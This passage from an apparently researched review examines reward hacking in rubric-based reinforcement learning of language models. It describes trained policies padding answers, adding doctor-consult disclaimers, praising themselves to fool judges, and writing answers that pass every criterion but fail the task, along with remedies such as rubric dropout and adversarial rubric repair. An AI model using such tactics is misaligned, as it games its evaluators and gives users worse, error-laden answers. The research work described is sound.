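| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The HealthBench result matters because many studies of rubric training use HealthBench as their main evidence of improvement. This policy's score on the physicians' rubrics rose from 21% to 31%, yet its overall rating without a rubric fell slightly. A higher HealthBench score shows that answers meet more of the physicians' criteria, but they may still be worse overall.

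The conflict was much milder with the physicians' rubrics. Judges without a rubric agreed with the physicians' rubric about half the time when it favoured the trained model's answer, and 74% of the time when it favoured the untrained model's. Unlike the model-written rubrics, the physicians' rubrics helped predict the overall preference.

The overall rating also fell less when the training judge was more accurate. In medicine, it fell by about 2.3 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by about 1 point with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by about 1.7 points with GPT-4o-mini and by about 0.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. Even in the best of these four runs, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons judged without a rubric.

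### How far to trust the judges without a rubric

These judges are also language models, so their preferences may not match those of doctors or patients. They also had more guidance than the term "rubric-free" suggests. Their instructions listed the five qualities and required them to count false claims and to score a response with many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter one that is fully accurate. That scoring rule comes close to describing in advance the faults of the trained policy, which writes long answers with many claims.

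The scale for factual correctness also counts errors instead of measuring the share of claims that are wrong. An answer with one or two errors gets about 5, and an answer with three or four gets about 3. If 10% of a model's claims are false, an answer with 10 claims will typically contain one error and an answer with 30 will contain three. The longer answer gets the lower rating even though each of its claims is just as likely to be true. A patient might well care about the number of errors, since one piece of bad advice can cause harm. But if the judges had been told to rate the share of false claims, they might have preferred the untrained model less strongly.

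The human experts in Goel and colleagues' study usually preferred the trained model's research plans, despite finding them less clear and less feasible. Both studies suggest that rubric training improves coverage and makes other qualities somewhat worse, but their results differ on whether the result is better overall. Goel and colleagues' judge withheld credit when the relevant part of a plan broke a general guideline, which may have limited the decline in those qualities.

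### What the rubrics reward

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to the imbalance described earlier, in which 90.2% of the weight rewards a response for containing something and only 8.6% covers forbidden content and verified correctness. The table breaks down these totals and shows how often the policy met each type of criterion before and after training.

| What the criterion requires | Share of weight | Before | After |
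|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of particular items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| The absence of something undesirable | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Verified correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, which carry 8.4% of the weight but account for more than a fifth of the rise in the total score. Yet the safety rating given without a rubric fell slightly. A policy can meet a disclaimer criterion by telling the user to consult a doctor, without making the rest of its advice safer.

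During training, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. To see whether this growth was connected to the rubric, the researchers compared responses to the same prompt at eight points in training. Comparing responses to different prompts would have hidden the relationship, because hard prompts tend to produce both low scores and many errors.

Responses that met more of the criteria for including something tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but the share of their claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). This is consistent with a policy that makes more errors because it makes more claims. Meeting the criteria for leaving something out was not correlated with length.

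This evidence is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. Any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate across checkpoints, even if neither causes the other. A direct test would change the balance between presence and absence criteria and retrain the policy, which the researchers suggest but did not do. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closer, since grouping the same medical criteria recovered part of the quality lost with a weighted sum. That supports the idea that the form of the reward contributes to the problem, although the experiment didn't change the balance between presence and absence.

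### A run in which answers got shorter

Rubric training can make answers shorter. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 321 prompts from AdvancedIF, an instruction-following benchmark with expert-written criteria, using Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. After 25 training steps, the average rubric score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while the average response shrank by 33%, from 1,097 tokens to 733.

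Two differences from the Scale AI study could explain this. When a task consists of following explicit instructions, extra text can break one of them, such as a word limit. The rubrics also had only about 7 criteria per prompt, compared with about 26 in the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, so the policy could gain less reward by covering more points.

The 25 steps were also a small fraction of the training in the Scale AI study, where responses to HealthBench prompts were only 9% longer at step 25 of the medical run than at the start. Responses in the Autorubric run later grew from an average of 782 tokens in the third pass through the data to 1,452 in the fifth. But the validation score fell at the same time, to 0.629 by step 45, so the longer responses weren't getting higher rewards. This looks more like unstable training than reward hacking.

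The gain at step 25 is uncertain. Rao and Callison-Burch evaluated ten checkpoints on the 81 validation prompts and reported the best one's gain on those same prompts, so some of the gain is probably luck. The effect size they report implies a standard error of about 0.017, so the gain of 0.039 is only a little over two standard errors, even before allowing for the choice of checkpoint.

They also generated new responses and had a different model, GPT-5.4-mini, judge them. The gain shrank to 0.023, which could easily be chance. Scores improved on 25 prompts, fell on 18 and stayed the same on 38. Perfect scores rose only from 25 to 26, compared with 21 to 30 under the original judge. Nobody compared the shorter answers with the old ones except by rubric score, so the run is better evidence that rubric training can shorten answers than that it improved them.

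### Criteria against known tricks

The simplest remedy is to add criteria that penalise tricks developers have already seen. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that policies produced odd artifacts and long self-evaluations to fool the judge, and proposed adding criteria against such behaviour. Huang and colleagues' veto on praise follows the same idea.

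A penalty must exceed the points a response gains from the trick it penalizes. Suppose padding helps a response to the bicarbonate question meet two more Important criteria, worth 1.4 points in total. If a new criterion awards 1.0 point for avoiding padding, the padded response loses that point but still scores 0.4 higher than it would without padding. A veto avoids this problem, but a single wrong verdict then removes the whole reward.

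Criteria of this kind also depend on someone noticing the trick. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, self-praise didn't take over until after step 450, so a developer who inspected early responses would have had little reason to forbid it.

Experts wrote AdvancedIF's ordinary criteria, which makes the benchmark a more trustworthy standard than a model-written rubric. But a language model still decides whether a response meets those criteria, so a higher score does not mean that people read the answers and preferred them.

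### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, point out that writing criteria against known failures takes extra work. They instead leave the rubric unchanged and ignore a random selection of its criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. They score all the rollouts for a prompt on the same criteria, because otherwise one rollout could beat another just by getting an easier selection.

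In the bicarbonate example, suppose one step drops the three Important criteria. The remaining four are worth 3.2 points, so the rewards become 1.00 for A, 0.69 for B, 0.91 for C and 0.09 for D. C's advantage changes from −0.29 to +0.66, so training reinforces C, the response that gives the dose. At another step, the method might drop both Essential criteria and the warning about overcorrection. C then gets no reward, and B ties with A.

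These changes roughly cancel out over many steps. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average advantage under dropout is just a smaller version of the original:

average advantage = (1 − f) × original advantage

Here f is the share of criteria dropped. Dropout therefore doesn't correct a rubric that favours B over C, and it adds noise, most of all for responses that depend on a single criterion. Suppose X is one point ahead of its group because of one criterion, while Y is ahead by a quarter of a point on each of four. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average half a point, but X's lead is always 1 or 0, while Y's is usually between 0.25 and 0.75.

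Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of shortcuts that satisfy a single criterion, though they call this an intuition, not an established mechanism. The idea would explain less about padding, which can earn credit on many criteria and so behaves more like Y.

They tested the method by training Qwen3 policies of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, also graded each policy's responses to prompts from the HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA benchmarks. Without dropout, the largest medical policy's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, to 72%.

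The table gives the average score with Claude between steps 400 and 600, after most of the policies had started to decline.

| Field | Policy size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Medicine | 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine | 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Science | 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |
| Science | 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
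| Science | 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

The gains in science are fairly large and appear at every size and both dropout rates. The gains in medicine are less certain. The largest, 3.0 points for the 4B policy, comes from a run that scored 26.2. When the researchers repeated that run, it scored 23.1, almost the same as the policy trained without dropout. They repeated very few of their other runs, so similar variation could account for all the gains in medicine.

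Dropout also slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. The 8B science policy trained without dropout peaked at 67.5%, ten points above the later average of the best dropout run, so a developer who knew when to stop training would gain more from stopping than from dropout. But knowing when to stop requires a better judge or a measure such as the self-internalization gap, while dropout adds no judge calls.

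Another problem is that criteria in a rubric can overlap. If three criteria reward the same thing and each is independently dropped 50% of the time, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group as a unit. This scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six settings. But the 2.8-point gain comes from the 4B medical policy, where they compared only the later of two runs for each method. Averaging both runs reduces the gain to about 0.9.

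Claude graded the responses using the benchmarks' rubrics, and no people graded them. The experiment therefore shows whether improvements hold up under a stronger judge and different criteria, but it can't detect faults that those criteria also miss. There were other signs that the late responses were poor. Without dropout, many were repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late response from the 8B science policy ran to the length limit.

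### Attacking the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to repair the rubric before the policy can exploit it. In one of their examples, the user asks for the capital of France and the rubric checks only that the answer is Paris, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks.

RubricArmor automatically searches for answers that pass every criterion in a rubric but fail the task. One model tries to write such an answer and describes what is wrong with it. A judge then grades the answer against the rubric. If it passes, a quality judge that can't see the rubric decides whether the fault is real and serious.

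Tkachenko and colleagues' Rubricon also uses deliberately bad responses, but as one step in a longer procedure. Once a quality judge confirms that a response is faulty, another model revises the rubric. The revision must make that response fail at least one criterion, and a reviewer checks that it hasn't damaged the other criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds but stops early after three in a row without an accepted change.

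The repairs lengthened the rubrics only slightly, from an average of 4.36 criteria to 4.66 on one benchmark. The researchers used nine sets of paired responses to test how often the rubrics gave the better response the higher score. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt did so 70.1% of the time on average, and the repaired ones did so 77.1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' method, which refines rubrics by comparing strong responses, reached 74.0%.

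Writing out the bad response seems essential. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible faults, and 72.8% when it wrote responses that passed the rubric but had no deliberate faults.

The search can miss two kinds of flaw. First, the same language model performs every step except applying the rubric, so it will neither plant nor confirm a medical error that it doesn't recognise. Second, the search counts an attack as successful only if the response passes every criterion. GRPO reinforces any response that scores above its group's average, so it can reinforce a trick that gets most of the marks but that the search would not count.

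To test the rubrics, Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained three small policies with GRPO on 2,000 WildChat prompts. Across five measures of general ability, RubricArmor produced the best result in 13 of 15 cases. Four of the measures come from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a judge picks the better of two answers without a prompt-specific rubric. These four are closer to Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison than a HealthBench score is, and the trained policies beat their untrained versions on them. Even the unrepaired rubrics usually led to some improvement. So rubric training doesn't always produce answers that judges rate lower when they don't have the rubric, at least on general prompts with only four or five criteria.

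Some of the improvement still came from longer answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, training with RubricArmor raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 27.7% to 39.6%, but the length-controlled rate rose only from 28.9% to 33.6%. For the 3-billion-parameter policy, correcting for length made almost no difference. RubricArmor had the highest score on every measure that controlled for length or style, which the paper calls "indirect evidence" that it reduces reward hacking.

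They also tested the policies on HealthBench-Hard, where the gains went beyond completeness. The 7-billion-parameter policy rose from 13.6 to 18.4 on completeness, from 21.4 to 23.8 on accuracy and from 52.7 to 56.3 on communication. Training with Zhang and colleagues' rubrics instead lowered its communication score to 51.2. These results are better than Mahmoud and colleagues', but HealthBench also scores answers with a rubric, and Mahmoud and colleagues' policy improved on HealthBench while its rating without a rubric fell.

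GPT-4.1 judged all the trained policies, and no people compared their answers. The training judge was GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model from the same family. If the two share a bias toward a certain kind of answer, the policies could have learned to produce it, and this would appear as an improvement in the final tests.
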